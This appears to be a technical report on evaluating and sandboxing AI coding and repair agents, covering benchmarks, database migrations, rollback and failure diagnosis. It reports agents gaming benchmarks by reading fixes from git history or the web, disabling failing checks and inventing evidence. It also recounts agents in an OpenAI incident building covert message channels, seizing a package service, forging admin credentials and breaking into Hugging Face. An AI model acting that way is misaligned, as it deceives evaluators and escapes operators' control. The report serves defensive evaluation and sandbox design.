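| All of SREGym | 90, including the 34 above | The same | 78.5%, Stratus with Sonnet 4.6 |
| InfraBench | 12, from power control to databases | Every check for the task passes, in some cases including a restart or cleanup | 77.8%, Claude Code with Fable 5 |
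| Incident-Arena | 20, in three applications | The service runs normally under traffic, the repair lasts, and nothing outside the permitted scope has changed | 64.3%, Codex with GPT-6 Astra |

The SREGym results in the table come from runs without the extra disturbances. The percentages can't be ranked against each other because the tasks and models differ too much between environments. In InfraBench, agents passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair lasted and 38.9% on cleanup, although the cleanup figure comes from only two tasks.

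Fu and colleagues found that agents carried out every action in the reference solution in 1,638 of 2,967 recorded attempts, but only 59% of those attempts passed. In about half of the failures, the agent stopped before the service had recovered, for example with work still backlogged or duplicate records from the original fault still in the database. Most of the other failures came from unsafe changes, such as raising a connection limit too far after correcting it. Setting the models to reason for longer helped little. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, while the average cost per attempt more than doubled.

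### The payments migration at full size

Databases may be a particular weakness. Fu and colleagues cite DBA-Bench, a benchmark on live PostgreSQL databases, in which human administrators made safe repairs in 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated system.

Suppose the agent's new script works out the currency of each old payment from the customer's country, taking 50 microseconds a row. It would finish 1,000 test rows in 0.05 seconds, but five million rows, roughly the size of the shop's table, would take just over four minutes. For a larger shop with 200 million rows, it would take about 2.8 hours. These estimates assume that the time per row stays constant, but it may rise once the table is too large to fit in memory.

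Whether customers notice depends on locking. In PostgreSQL, adding a column briefly locks the table against all other reads and writes. Many migration tools run the whole script as one transaction, so the script would hold this lock until it had filled in every row, and the larger shop would be unable to record sales for 2.8 hours. The test passes because the test copy has no customer traffic for the lock to block.

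A fast script can also delay sales. If a long report is reading the table, the migration has to wait for it, and new sales queue behind the migration. Recent versions of PostgreSQL can add a required column almost instantly if every row gets the same fixed default, so the fastest repair is to label every old payment as US dollars, even though that is wrong.

A better test would use a masked branch with the full number of rows and generate traffic like that of a busy hour. Incident-Arena offers a model for it. Fu and colleagues measure the healthy system first, to establish normal delays and error rates. After the agent stops, they keep traffic running for three minutes, and they check whether the repair survives a restart or a repeat of whatever triggered the fault. For the payments table, the developer would want to measure:

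- the longest time a sale waits and the number of sales that fail, including while a long report is running;
- how much disk space the migration uses and how far any standby copies of the database fall behind;
- the total for each currency afterwards, compared with the payment processor's own records;
- whether the old version of the shop's software, which does not supply a currency, can still record sales while the new version is being rolled out.

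The last check would fail if the column became compulsory at once. A safer migration first adds the column as optional, then installs software that fills it in for new sales. It then updates the old rows in batches, each in its own transaction, and makes the column compulsory only at the end. At 50 microseconds a row, a batch of 10,000 takes half a second. The larger shop still needs 20,000 batches and at least 2.8 hours, but sales continue, and a refund that changes a row in the current batch waits at most about half a second.

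The branch may still have slower disks or fewer processors than production, so the measured times are estimates. If production behaves differently, a lock timeout limits the damage by stopping the script when it cannot get a lock within, say, two seconds.

### When the copy contains the answer

A copy can also contain information the agent shouldn't have. In SWE-bench Verified and related benchmarks, an agent gets a repository as it stood just before a bug was fixed and has to write the fix. Checking out that version resets the visible files, but git's history may still contain every commit up to the day the repository was copied. In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified reported that agents could find later changes in that history.

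CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, searched its own test records late that year. It found that Claude Opus 4 had opened later commits, but never the one containing the fix for its task. Newer models used such shortcuts more. Jain used a model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor. The agent extracted the fix from the repository's history in 9% of attempts and found it on the public web in 57%. When Jain's team closed off the history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

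The effect of history alone is less certain. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) reports that removing later commits from SWE-bench Pro, with no other change, lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score from 57.45% to 50.58%. Jain found that restricting both history and web access lowered Opus 4.6's score by less than one point. The two experiments used different harnesses, and Jain notes that prompt wording affects how often agents look for the answer. They did so more often when told to keep working without stopping.

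*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that had to fix a bug introduced by an earlier change. The agent searched the code's history for the issue number and found the existing fix. Searching the history is normal engineering practice, so the fault lay in how the researchers had prepared the copy of the code.

SWE-bench's maintainers removed later history from their environment images and did further cleaning in early 2026, but teams that had already downloaded the images still had copies containing that history. Related benchmarks needed their own repairs. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that the code used to prepare a multilingual version had cleaned only the Python projects. For projects in other languages, it had disconnected the repository from its online original but left the local history intact. None of the eight models *Claw-SWE-Bench*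 compared scored higher after a full cleaning, and Claude Opus 4.7's score fell by 8.0 percentage points.

Jain's team deletes the history before the agent starts and creates a new repository with a single commit. This is thorough, but it also removes older commits that a developer could legitimately consult. Superconductor's *Preventing agent cheating* describes a more selective method that deletes only the commits after the starting one and the references that lead to them. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) instead forbids two commands for reading history and fails any run that uses them. This is weaker because the later commits remain in the copy and other git commands can reach them.

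An agent may still be able to find the answer after the repository is cleaned. CAISI saw OpenAI's o3 use a package manager to install the latest version of the library it was supposed to fix and read the repaired code. An allowlist that permits package registries, such as the one Jain's team uses, could still allow this. CAISI now runs its coding tests fully offline. Some answers are also in the model itself. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every leading model tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem statement for some tasks.

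A company that tests agents on its own past bugs can have the same leak. The payments repair avoids this problem because no fix exists yet, and the agent can learn from earlier migrations. But if somebody committed a production password and later deleted the file, the password is still in the history. The developer should search the history for such secrets before giving the agent a full clone, and replace any that turn up.

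### Separating the proposal from its application

An agent that holds production credentials can bypass the test copy and change production directly. The usual safeguard is to let the agent propose a change and have a separate system apply it with its own credentials.

Podala Narasimha's design for Kubernetes divides the agent's tools into three groups. Tools that observe can read logs and measurements without approval. Tools that propose can open a pull request (a set of changes for others to review) or prepare a dry run. Tools that act change the system directly, and in production they need a person's approval. Most repairs go through pull requests. After a person merges one, a deployment tool such as Argo CD or Flux applies it and keeps a record so the team can reverse it.

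Some actions, such as restarting a failing service, do not fit into a pull request. In this design, a gateway between the agent and its tools holds the request and shows an engineer the exact arguments and a comparison from a dry run. The approval covers only that request and expires, so the agent cannot reuse it for something else. Kubernetes blocks any agent's attempt to delete a production workload, even if the agent bypasses the gateway. Podala Narasimha has not measured how well the design works.

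Before a person reviews the change, the deployment system should run its own tests on the submitted version. It should not rely on the agent's report of earlier tests or on test files the agent could have edited. CAISI found that OpenAI's o4-mini passed the tests for 5 of 498 SWE-bench Verified tasks without a general fix, in one case by disabling the check that had been failing. Several models also tried to edit the tests but failed because the benchmark restores the original files before grading. The shop can also restore the original test files and keep some tests hidden from the agent, such as the comparison of currency totals. The deployment system's tests run code that the agent wrote, so they need their own sandbox.

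A change can pass its tests and still be bad. In METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed agents' patches alongside the original human fixes and would have rejected many of the agents' patches that had passed the benchmark's tests. A reviewer of the payments migration might notice that the agent's script infers the currency from the customer's country, which is wrong for a buyer in Switzerland who pays in euros. Every test would have passed if the agent's test data was based on the same assumption.

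Podala Narasimha acknowledges that an agent under an attacker's influence could submit a subtly harmful pull request, and that the only defence would be the quality of the review. The reviewer of the payments change should therefore see the script, the measurements from the full-size branch, the rule for choosing currencies, and a sample of rows from before and after the change. If the reviewer approves, the deployment system runs that exact version of the script, using a database password that the agent has never had.

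## What does a failed attempt leave behind, and can it be undone?

Suppose the agent tries the safer version of the payments migration on a masked branch with five million rows. The script adds the `currency` column and starts filling it in batches. In batch 251 of 500, the script reaches a customer with no recorded country and stops. The database rolls back that batch but keeps the 250 before it. Half the rows now have a currency, and a second run of the script would fail at its first step because the column already exists.

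The half-filled column is leftover state, meaning anything that remains after a run ends, whether files, processes, credentials, cache entries or outside effects. The developer can easily remove this one by discarding the branch. Other leftovers may be on the developer's own disk, in a service that several agents share, or in somebody's inbox, and deleting the sandbox doesn't remove them.

### What deleting the sandbox removes

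| Kind of leftover | Example from the payments repair | Does deleting the sandbox remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Working files | A half-edited script; a temporary export of rows | Yes, on the sandbox's own disk. No, in a project directory shared with the host |
| Running processes | A test server still connected to the database | Yes, with a container or microVM. With process rules alone, the harness has to stop each process |
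| Caches and package stores | Compiled files; a downloaded library | Yes, if the cache is private. No, if it is on the host or several runs share it |
| Credentials issued during the run | A key for the payment processor's test mode | Only the sandbox's copy. The key works until it expires or the issuer revokes it |
| Shared services | The database branch; a file uploaded to a package service | No |
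| Outside effects | A test email; a pull request | No |

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files. The reports date from February 2024 to March 2026 and cover 13 harnesses. Of these, 207 described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Where those reports gave enough detail, the harm extended outside the project in 42% of cases. The user could not fully recover in 40% of cases, needed substantial work to recover in 29%, such as restoring a backup, and could easily reverse the harm in 31%, for example with git. These figures probably overstate how often an ordinary mistake is permanent, because people are more likely to post about a wiped drive than about a file they restored in a minute.

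Credentials are easy to forget because nothing on the disk shows that they still work. Rashidi's survey describes PORTICO, a system designed to prevent "lingering authority", where a permission outlasts the subtask it was granted for. PORTICO issues time-limited tokens and revokes them as soon as the subtask ends, but it can do this only for credentials it issued. If the agent found an old database password in a configuration file, somebody has to notice this and change the password.

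### How a snapshot and rollback work

A snapshot saves the environment's state, and a rollback restores it. Many coding agents use git for this, but git restores only the files it tracks. Zhong and colleagues point out that this excludes files outside the repository and those git is configured to ignore, which are often the sensitive ones. The agent can also delete git's history, because it is stored in an ordinary directory.

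Resetting files with Git also doesn't change the memory of running programs. If the agent resets the files while a Python process is running, the process may keep the discarded code in memory, and the next test may mix the discarded and restored versions. A full rollback therefore has to restore files and memory from the same moment.

Dong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DeltaBox*, describe a sandbox that does this by saving only the differences between one state and the next:

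1. The sandbox waits until the agent's current command has finished, so that no file is half-written.
2. It makes the current layer of files read-only and puts an empty, writable layer on top. When the agent changes a file, the new version goes into the top layer and the old one stays intact below.
3. It makes a suspended copy of the running process. Like the database branch, this copy is copy-on-write, so it takes up little extra memory at first.
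4. To roll back, the sandbox stops the current process, switches to the file layers that belong to the chosen snapshot and wakes a copy of the suspended process. It accepts the next command only when both are in place.

This uses few resources because a single step changes little. In the runs Dong and colleagues analysed, the average step altered about 0.005% of the file data and 12.2% of the process memory.

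The DeltaBox paper measures rollback speed on recorded searches in which a model tries several repairs for a bug from SWE-bench Verified and backtracks from the poor ones. A search involved about 28 rollbacks on average. Each took a mean of 1.86 milliseconds in DeltaBox, compared with 425 in E2B and 644 in CubeSandbox, two sandboxes that restore a whole virtual machine. DeltaBox needed 10.83 milliseconds to take a snapshot, and did this while the agent was waiting for the model. Snapshots and rollbacks used over 40% of the running time in the other two sandboxes and 1–2% in DeltaBox. A search that backtracks constantly would therefore take nearly twice as long in the other two, though a developer who rolls back once in an afternoon won't notice the difference.

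DeltaBox gains some of this speed by restoring less. It leaves the virtual machine running and resets only the agent's processes and the project files. Any settings the agent changed outside the project would survive, as would any tampering with the guest kernel. DeltaBox is therefore suited to undoing a failed repair so that the agent can try another. After running code that may be hostile, it is safer to discard the whole virtual machine.

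### Deciding when to roll back

A rollback also needs a trigger, which can be harder to get right than restoring the files. The simplest trigger is the exit code, a number that every program returns when it finishes, with zero meaning success. *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (Yan, 2025) describes a prototype that treats each command as a transaction. It blocks commands on a destructive list and runs commands on a harmless list without copying anything first. Before any other command, it copies the whole project. If the command returns an error code, the prototype restores the copy. Otherwise, it deletes the copy.

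In Yan's own test, the prototype rolled back all 20 induced failures. The project was 250 MB of Python, and the agent used a model with 26 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Copying the project raised the time to install a package from 4.69 to 6.51 seconds. Yan reports a 14.5% overhead, but the two times imply 39%.

The 100% result covers only commands that exit with an error code. A script that wrongly labels every payment as US dollars still exits with code zero, which signals success, so the prototype deletes the copy that could have reversed the change. In the reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, agents and attackers also bypassed lists of forbidden commands by using other commands with the same effect.

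Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that lets the user see an agent's changes before deciding whether to keep them. When the agent writes to a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and leaves the real file untouched, but the agent sees the project as if the change had happened. After each command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and gives the agent a list of the files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent can return to any earlier snapshot, but only the user can commit the changes to the real files.

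To test this, they wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command does hidden damage, such as a code formatter that also deletes documentation. In eight tasks, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 saw the damage in the list of changes and reversed it. In the other three, it mistook the damage for part of the job. One deployment script, for example, copied the source code elsewhere and deleted the original. The real files were still intact, so the user could have rejected the changes. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which makes an unexpected deletion easy to spot. After a build that changes thousands of files, both the agent and the user would be more likely to miss one.

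In a test based on real Linux kernel development, the only delay YoloFS added was 3.5 seconds to commit more than 100,000 files at the end. On 112 simple file tasks, Claude Code succeeded about as often with YoloFS as without it (99% and 98%), and requests for the user's attention fell from 0.9 to 0.4 per task. YoloFS does not restore running processes. It also cannot undo an agent's reading of a password, so it prompts the user before the agent opens files outside the project.

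Changes to a live cloud system are harder to undo, because nobody can keep them all in a separate store while customers are using the system. *STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025), which repairs faults on Kubernetes, reverses individual changes instead. It runs a plan of at most 20 commands and saves the state of the affected component before each change. It then compares the fault's severity before and after the plan, using a weighted count of alerts, missed service targets and unhealthy machines. If the severity has risen, it restores the saved states in reverse order and can try another plan. It refuses actions that it cannot reverse or replaces them with ones it can, for instance by moving a file to a backup disk instead of deleting it.

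With GPT-4o, STRATUS solved nine of 13 repair problems from AIOpsLab. When Chen and colleagues let it retry without first undoing the failed attempt, it solved three, and with a single attempt it solved two. The retries without undo took longer on average than the full system (1,222 seconds against 812), so the full system's advantage did not come from having more time. Thirteen problems are too few for a precise estimate, but the results suggest that retrying helps little unless the system first undoes the failed attempt.

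Chen and colleagues prove that severity never ends up higher than it started, provided that undo is exact and only one agent changes the system at a time. The proof does not cover severity while a plan is running. In one of their examples, a faulty update doubles the severity from 15 to 30 before the undo brings it back to 15. In a live shop, customers would experience the worse fault in the meantime, and restoring the old settings would not recover lost sales. The severity measure also depends on alerts, and a table full of wrong currencies may not trigger one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that exact undo is still difficult for data inside applications and for interactions with outside systems.

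### Effects that have no undo

All these designs restore only what they control. As Yan notes, restoring a project's files does not undo a request the agent has already sent to another company's server.

A compensating action is still possible in such cases. It counteracts an earlier action without erasing it. A refund compensates for a mistaken charge, but both entries stay on the customer's statement, and the customer was without the money in the meantime. *POLAR* (2026), a paper on preventing risky tool calls, traces the method to Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem's 1987 work on databases. They divided a long job into steps and gave each one a compensating step. If the job fails, the system runs the compensating steps for the completed steps in reverse order. The order matters because later steps often depend on earlier ones. For example, a cloud provider may refuse to delete a network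 while a machine is still attached to it.

Rolling back can cause new outside effects. *Revisable by Design* (2026) distinguishes an agent's context, the text the model receives, from the state of the outside world. The harness can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but it can reverse only some of the outside changes. If it cuts back the context after the agent has sent an email, the agent has no record of the email and may well send it again. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep state between sessions, lists duplicated effects after a restart among the known failures. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) describes ACRFence, a system that records irreversible effects and uses the record to restrict what the agent may retry after a rollback. Such a record has to be stored outside the snapshot, or the rollback would erase it too.

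Delaying an outside effect is usually better than compensating for it afterward. *Cordon* (2026) proposes transactions that cover a whole task. Changes to local files happen immediately, because the system can reverse them, while emails and similar effects wait in a queue until the task has passed its checks. If the attempt fails, the queued effects never happen. This won't work when the agent needs a response to continue, such as a confirmation from a payment processor. Once an effect has left the queue, the system can't reverse it as it would a local change.

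Compensating actions can fail as well. Deleting a cloud machine that the agent started requires permission, which the clean-up may already have revoked. *Always-On Agents* found no research that measures how well agents reverse outside effects after their authority has lapsed. Only 27 of the 435 works it reviewed offered any form of rollback.

A compensating action may not exist for disclosed information. *Can You Undo It?* argues that restoring a local file does not show that a disclosure has been undone. Changing a leaked password makes the leaked copy useless, but there is no equivalent fix for a customer's leaked purchase history.

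### Cleaning up after the payments migration

Suppose the developer had also given the agent access to the shop's email service, and the harness had obtained a key for the payment processor's test mode. Before the migration failed, the agent ran the test suite, which made a few fake charges and emailed a receipt. The masking program had invented the recipient's address, but that address belonged to a real person.

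Discarding the branch removes the new column and the 2.5 million currency values in it. Deleting the sandbox removes the test server, the caches and any edits on the sandbox's own disk. If the agent was working in a shared project directory, the broken script is still there.

The email has already been sent. The possible compensating action is a second message asking the recipient to ignore the first, but for a single receipt with invented details, that may be more of a nuisance than silence. If the receipt had shown a real customer's purchase, the shop would have to treat it as a disclosure of personal data. In either case, later tests should use a stand-in for the email service.

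The key still works, and deleting the sandbox may not have removed the last copy. If a command printed the key, the key is also in the trace and in the prompts that the harness sent to the model provider. The developer should first cancel the fake charges, since that may require the key, and then revoke the key at the payment processor. The next attempt can start from a fresh branch, with a new key and a note that the receipt has already gone out.

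### Leftovers that connected separate runs at OpenAI

In 2026, files left in a shared service connected training and test runs that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. Each run had its own container, but many used the same internal package service and the same login for it. Files that a run put in that service therefore outlasted its sandbox. OpenAI describes the sequence in its technical report on how its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A later section covers the break-in.

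On 8 May, an agent in a training run needed online documents to complete a spreadsheet but could not reach them. It tried to get them through the package service. The attempt failed but left a file in the service. On 12 May, an agent in another training run was missing a file. It reasoned that an agent elsewhere might have the file and wrote a note to the package service asking for it. From the next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, until the service had become a message board. The shared login already allowed agents to write the notes, so they did not have to exploit any flaw.

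By early July, agents had taken control of the package service and their traffic had brought it down. On 5 July, OpenAI took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI also stopped giving new runs the shared login. Security tests resumed on 7 July, and a day later agents were leaving each other messages again, this time in folder names.

Some of what carried over was behaviour the model had learned, which cleaning up a server does not remove. OpenAI had trained the model behind those agents while the message board existed. A later OpenAI review found that agents had occasionally learned to communicate through improvised channels during training, and that the training had reinforced this.

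The service's cache also carried material between runs. Beginning on 9 July, an agent worked to replace a trusted container image in the cache with its own. It succeeded, but OpenAI found no evidence that another run used the replacement. On 19 July, agents running a different model found access material that earlier runs had left in a part of the cache that required no login. This material let them create new administrator credentials, and they regained control of the service. To stop this, the operator has to replace the key that the service uses to sign all credentials, because revoking individual ones is not enough.

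### Wiping the environment and keeping the evidence

After an incident like this, responders have reason to erase everything the agents touched, because the next run may pick up whatever is left. But what is left may also be the only evidence of what happened. On 20 July, OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its agents had created, disabled 311 storage areas that they had used for messages, and began to rebuild the compromised systems. It preserved the files that agents had stored in an outside account before removing them. Those files included credentials for Hugging Face, and when OpenAI got in touch, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them in response to its own break-in. This helped establish that the two companies were investigating the same incident.

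Rollback tools often destroy evidence in normal use. Zhong and colleagues point out that ZFS, a file system with built-in snapshots, discards everything recorded after the restored snapshot, including signs of what went wrong. Yan's prototype likewise replaces the failed state with the earlier copy. YoloFS keeps the abandoned changes when an agent goes back to an earlier snapshot, so the user can still review them. But if the user rejects the whole session, YoloFS deletes the history along with the changes, so anyone who wants to study the failure has to copy the history first.

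Keeping everything is risky too. A copy of a failed sandbox may contain customer data, harmful code or notes to other agents, and a copy of its memory can include any key that a program was using at the time. Responders can preserve the evidence and still delete the sandbox if they store the evidence where no agent can read or change it. They can pause the sandbox and cut its network connection, then copy its disk, its trace and the logs of any shared service to that storage before deleting the original sandbox. If they suspect an attack, they should revoke the agent's credentials immediately and use new ones for any compensating actions.

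An ordinary failure requires keeping much less. For the payments migration, it is enough to keep the trace with the key blanked out, the script, the error message and a masked copy of the row with the missing country. A full image of the sandbox's memory would add little useful information, and the key could leak from it.

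## What can be learned from a failed attempt?

The failed payments migration left behind a trace, a script, an error message and the row that stopped it. These show where the script stopped but not necessarily why. The developer needs to know the cause before asking for another attempt, because the same error could come from the script, the test copy, the agent's permissions or the task itself.

### Evidence worth keeping

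| Evidence | Question it answers | Payments example |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | What did the agent see and do, and in what order? | It read the definition of the customers table but never counted the customers without a country |
| File differences | What did it change? | The migration script and, unexpectedly, one test |
| Exit codes | Which command failed first? | The migration tool returned an error; every earlier command returned zero |
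| Test output | How did the result differ from the expected one? | Batch 251 found no country for one customer |
| Refused actions | What did the sandbox or harness block? | A download from a site that is not on the allowlist |
| Environment version | What did the attempt run on? | The image digest, database version, network rules and masking settings |
| Final snapshot | What state did the attempt leave? | A `currency` column with half its rows filled |

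Refused actions need a separate log because some sandboxes, including bubblewrap, make a forbidden file look like a missing one in the trace.

The final snapshot is useful for inspection but is often taken too late for a rerun, as with the half-filled column here. The harness should therefore also save earlier snapshots, ideally one before each command that changes something.

The code's behavior when run is stronger evidence than the agent's account of it. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) describes a review of 263 failed coding runs. The reviewers assigned causes based on the code and the results of running it, and used the agent's tool calls and messages to find where the agent had made the relevant decision.

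### Four causes of the same error

The payments script reported that it could not find a country for a customer. At least four faults could produce that message. Each rerun below starts from the same snapshot, taken just before batch 251, and changes one thing.

| Cause | What happened | Rerun that tests for it |
|---|---|---|
| Broken environment | The customer has a country in production, but the masking program erased it | Same script and login, with the country copied from production into the masked row |
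| Missing permission | The country is in the branch, but the agent's login cannot see it, because PostgreSQL can hide rows without reporting an error | Same script and data, with a login that can see the whole branch |
| Wrong change | The customer has no country, but the order records the currency and the script never looks there | Same data and login, with a script that reads the order |
| Impossible task | Nobody recorded the currency of this payment anywhere | No rerun is conclusive |

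The developer should test the environment and the permissions first, with the script unchanged. A script that reads the order might pass in all of the first three cases, so trying that script first could hide a fault in the copy that will also affect the next task. A passing rerun explains only why the script stopped, and the script may still assign the wrong currency to a Swiss customer who pays in euros.

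A rerun cannot prove that a task is impossible. If the developer lets the currency column stay empty for this payment, the batch will pass regardless of why it failed before. A search that finds no currency for the payment in the orders, old logs or payment processor's records is better evidence. A person then has to decide whether to relax the requirement.

Agents are poor at reaching that conclusion themselves. *CodeTracer* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) compared five models on a large set of coding tasks. On tasks that none of the models could solve, the agents often invented evidence, presented placeholder output as a real result or stopped early. Filling the column with US dollars would be the same kind of evasion.

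Broken environments are common enough to check for routinely. Li and colleagues discarded 825 of 6,109 complete runs (13.5%) before analysis because the container was misconfigured or the task files were corrupt.

### Rerunning the agent

A migration script normally does the same thing each time it runs on the same data. An agent may not, so finding out why it wrote a faulty script takes several reruns. The developer restores the files and the conversation to a point before the decision, changes one thing (such as adding a count of customers without a country), and lets the agent continue. Repeating this shows how often the change helps.

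The developer also needs reruns with nothing changed, because agents sometimes succeed on a second try. In *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) build this comparison into a benchmark set in the simulated back office of an online shop. They restore a failed run to an earlier step, replace one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then do the same with the original action. The score is the success rate with the replacement minus the rate with the original.

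When Canale and Soulis restarted failed runs at random steps without changing anything, 27.7% of the continuations succeeded. At that rate, one success after a correction is weak evidence that the correction worked, but five in a row would happen by luck only about once in 600 tries. *CausalFlow* (2026) describes a looser method that treats a step as a cause if at least one of several replacements turns failure into success. Without a comparison group, this method can misidentify a harmless step as the cause.

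The restored state also has to match the original. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, tested this on 24 saved states from a benchmark in which tools fail at random, using a fixed program in place of a model. Five copies restored from the same snapshot always matched one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time.

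The snapshots had saved the data but not the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided which tool calls failed. Saving that position removed every difference. None of the differences had changed the final grade, so a check of only passes and failures would have missed them. A developer should therefore first restore the snapshot, continue without changes and compare the result with the original run. Exact agreement may be impossible with a hosted model, in which case the developer can only compare success rates over repeated runs.

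Sometimes an attempt fails because of an earlier run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite ChainSWE, a benchmark in which agents fix a series of bugs in one project. Agents fixed 58.9% of the bugs when they started each one from a correct repository, but 36.5% when they started from the code left by earlier repairs.

### Finding the cause by reading the trace

Reruns are slow and require a restorable environment, so researchers have also tried having a model read the trace and name the faulty step. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced this task and Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs. Human annotators marked the decisive step in each run, the earliest step whose correction would have led to success.

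MAST, also from 2025, sorts failures of multi-agent systems into 14 types. Its developers derived the types from 150 traces, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports that the full collection has more than 1,600. Such labels describe a run but don't establish why it failed. MAST's developers found that failures to verify work were also frequent in successful runs.

Several groups have since tested newer models or built larger datasets. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested recent commercial models on Who&When. *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026) collected failed coding runs in a dataset called RootSE, and Li and colleagues built a much larger one, CodeTraceBench. Who&When Pro contains runs into which researchers inserted an error at a known step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and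 Gao, 2026) examined whether scores on Who&When Pro measure what they appear to measure.

| Dataset | Runs | How researchers established the cause | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | 184, general tasks | Human annotators read the traces | Exact step in 52.4% of short runs and 39.3% of long ones |
| RootSE | 102, coding | Human annotators read the traces; corrected reruns succeeded for all 30 sampled labels | Exact step in 55.9% |
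| CodeTraceBench | About 3,300, coding | Human annotators traced back from the failing test | F1 score of 48.0% |
| Who&When Pro | 12,326, mixed | Researchers inserted the error | Exact step in 58.8% of one 311-run subset, for models without special training |
| ReplayRCA | 62, simulated office work | Reruns with and without the correction | Success rate up by 51.3 percentage points |

The F1 score combines the share of flagged steps that are faulty with the share of faulty steps that the method finds. The other columns also have some weaknesses. Zheng and colleagues probably tested only 28 long runs, because their percentages for those runs are all multiples of 1/28. If so, one more correct answer would add 3.6 points.

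The RootSE runs average 52 steps, and about three-quarters of their text is tool output. TrajAudit, the method tested on them, hides output that contains neither code changes nor words such as "error". It makes a first guess from the failing test, then lets an investigating agent reopen anything hidden. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it found the exact step in 52.0% of runs, compared with 30.4% for the best earlier methods.

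With Gemini 3.1 Pro, TrajAudit picked a step within three of the correct one in 70.6% of runs, which could save a developer a lot of reading. Its explanations were less reliable, matching the human one in 52.9% of cases at best. Wang, Xie and Huo kept only runs with exactly one failing test, so results on more complicated failures would probably be worse.

On some datasets, a shortcut can often find the step where a run went wrong. In one group of runs in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step was right 96% of the time. Xu and Gao found that in Who&When Pro, a simple classifier that looked at the words of each step separately identified the inserted error in 95% to 100% of runs from two agent systems.

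Models trained on such labels can learn a shortcut instead of learning to diagnose failures. In one of those systems, the agent's written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error. Xu and Gao trained small models on these runs. The models scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 points when the researchers filled in reasoning for the later steps. In another dataset, a word-based classifier beat GPT-4.1 on inserted errors but scored only 20.0% on natural failures, compared with 54.5% for GPT-4.1. Results on inserted errors are therefore a poor predictor of results on natural failures.

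Agreeing with a label also doesn't mean a model can repair the run. Canale and Soulis found that GPT-6 Astra was the model most likely to pick the step that most others picked, but its corrections ranked eighth of 13. That ranking is uncertain because none of the differences between models was statistically significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

### Why coding runs fail

The best evidence on what causes bad patches comes from checking the agent's reasoning against the code. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 400 runs by four open-weight models on SWE-bench Pro. A model extracted roughly 191 checkable claims about the task from each run, and an agent tested each claim against the repository and documentation. At least 9.6% of the claims were false.

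Most of the false claims did no harm. They appeared in 96.7% of successful runs, but in those runs the agent later noticed the mistake or the patch did not depend on it. However, the researchers traced 127 of 188 wrong patches to a false claim. In the payments repair, "every customer has a country" would be such a claim. Claims about how existing code behaves were false more often (13.5%) than claims about what the task required (5.5%), so a reviewer with limited time might check the claims about existing code first.

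To confirm these links between incorrect claims and defects, the researchers reran the agent and corrected the claim just before it submitted its patch. The agent then fixed the related defect in 89.0% of cases. With all such claims corrected, it completed only 11.7% of the failed tasks, partly because many patches had other defects.

Other studies classify failures by the stage at which the run went wrong. In *SWE-Next* (2026), 75.7% of failures were inadequate patches, 13.2% had no valid submission, 8.7% came from searching in the wrong place and 2.4% from the environment or harness. In RootSE, 41.2% of failures occurred in finding the right code and about 42% in writing the patch.

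The choice of model may explain part of this difference. According to *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026), a smaller Nemotron-3 model failed to find the right file in more than half of its unsuccessful runs. When the largest version failed, it had usually found the right lines but written a bad repair. The share of failures caused by environment faults probably depends on how many broken environments the researchers had already removed, a step Li and colleagues took.

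### Do failures improve later attempts?

An accurate diagnosis can help a great deal. In ReplayRCA, the best model raised the success rate by 51.3 points by replacing a single action, though it could not send the agent any explanation. For five of the 62 failures, none of the 13 models found a fix. Li and colleagues also report that CodeTracer's diagnoses enabled agents to complete tasks they had previously failed, with the same budget.

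A wrong diagnosis can make matters worse. In one ReplayRCA run, the only fault was an incomplete email to the customer, but Gemini 3.8 Flash changed the amount of a refund instead. All five continuations from that point failed, whereas three of five had succeeded when the agent repeated its original action.

How the harness presents the record may matter too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe an experiment on maths and logic problems in which models saw the same wrong claim under different labels. The models explicitly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it seemed to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared as their own earlier thought. This suggests that the harness should start a new attempt in a fresh conversation and present the failure record as an outside report. The harness should also restore the environment before retrying, since retries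 did little for the Kubernetes repair system STRATUS unless it had undone the failed attempt.

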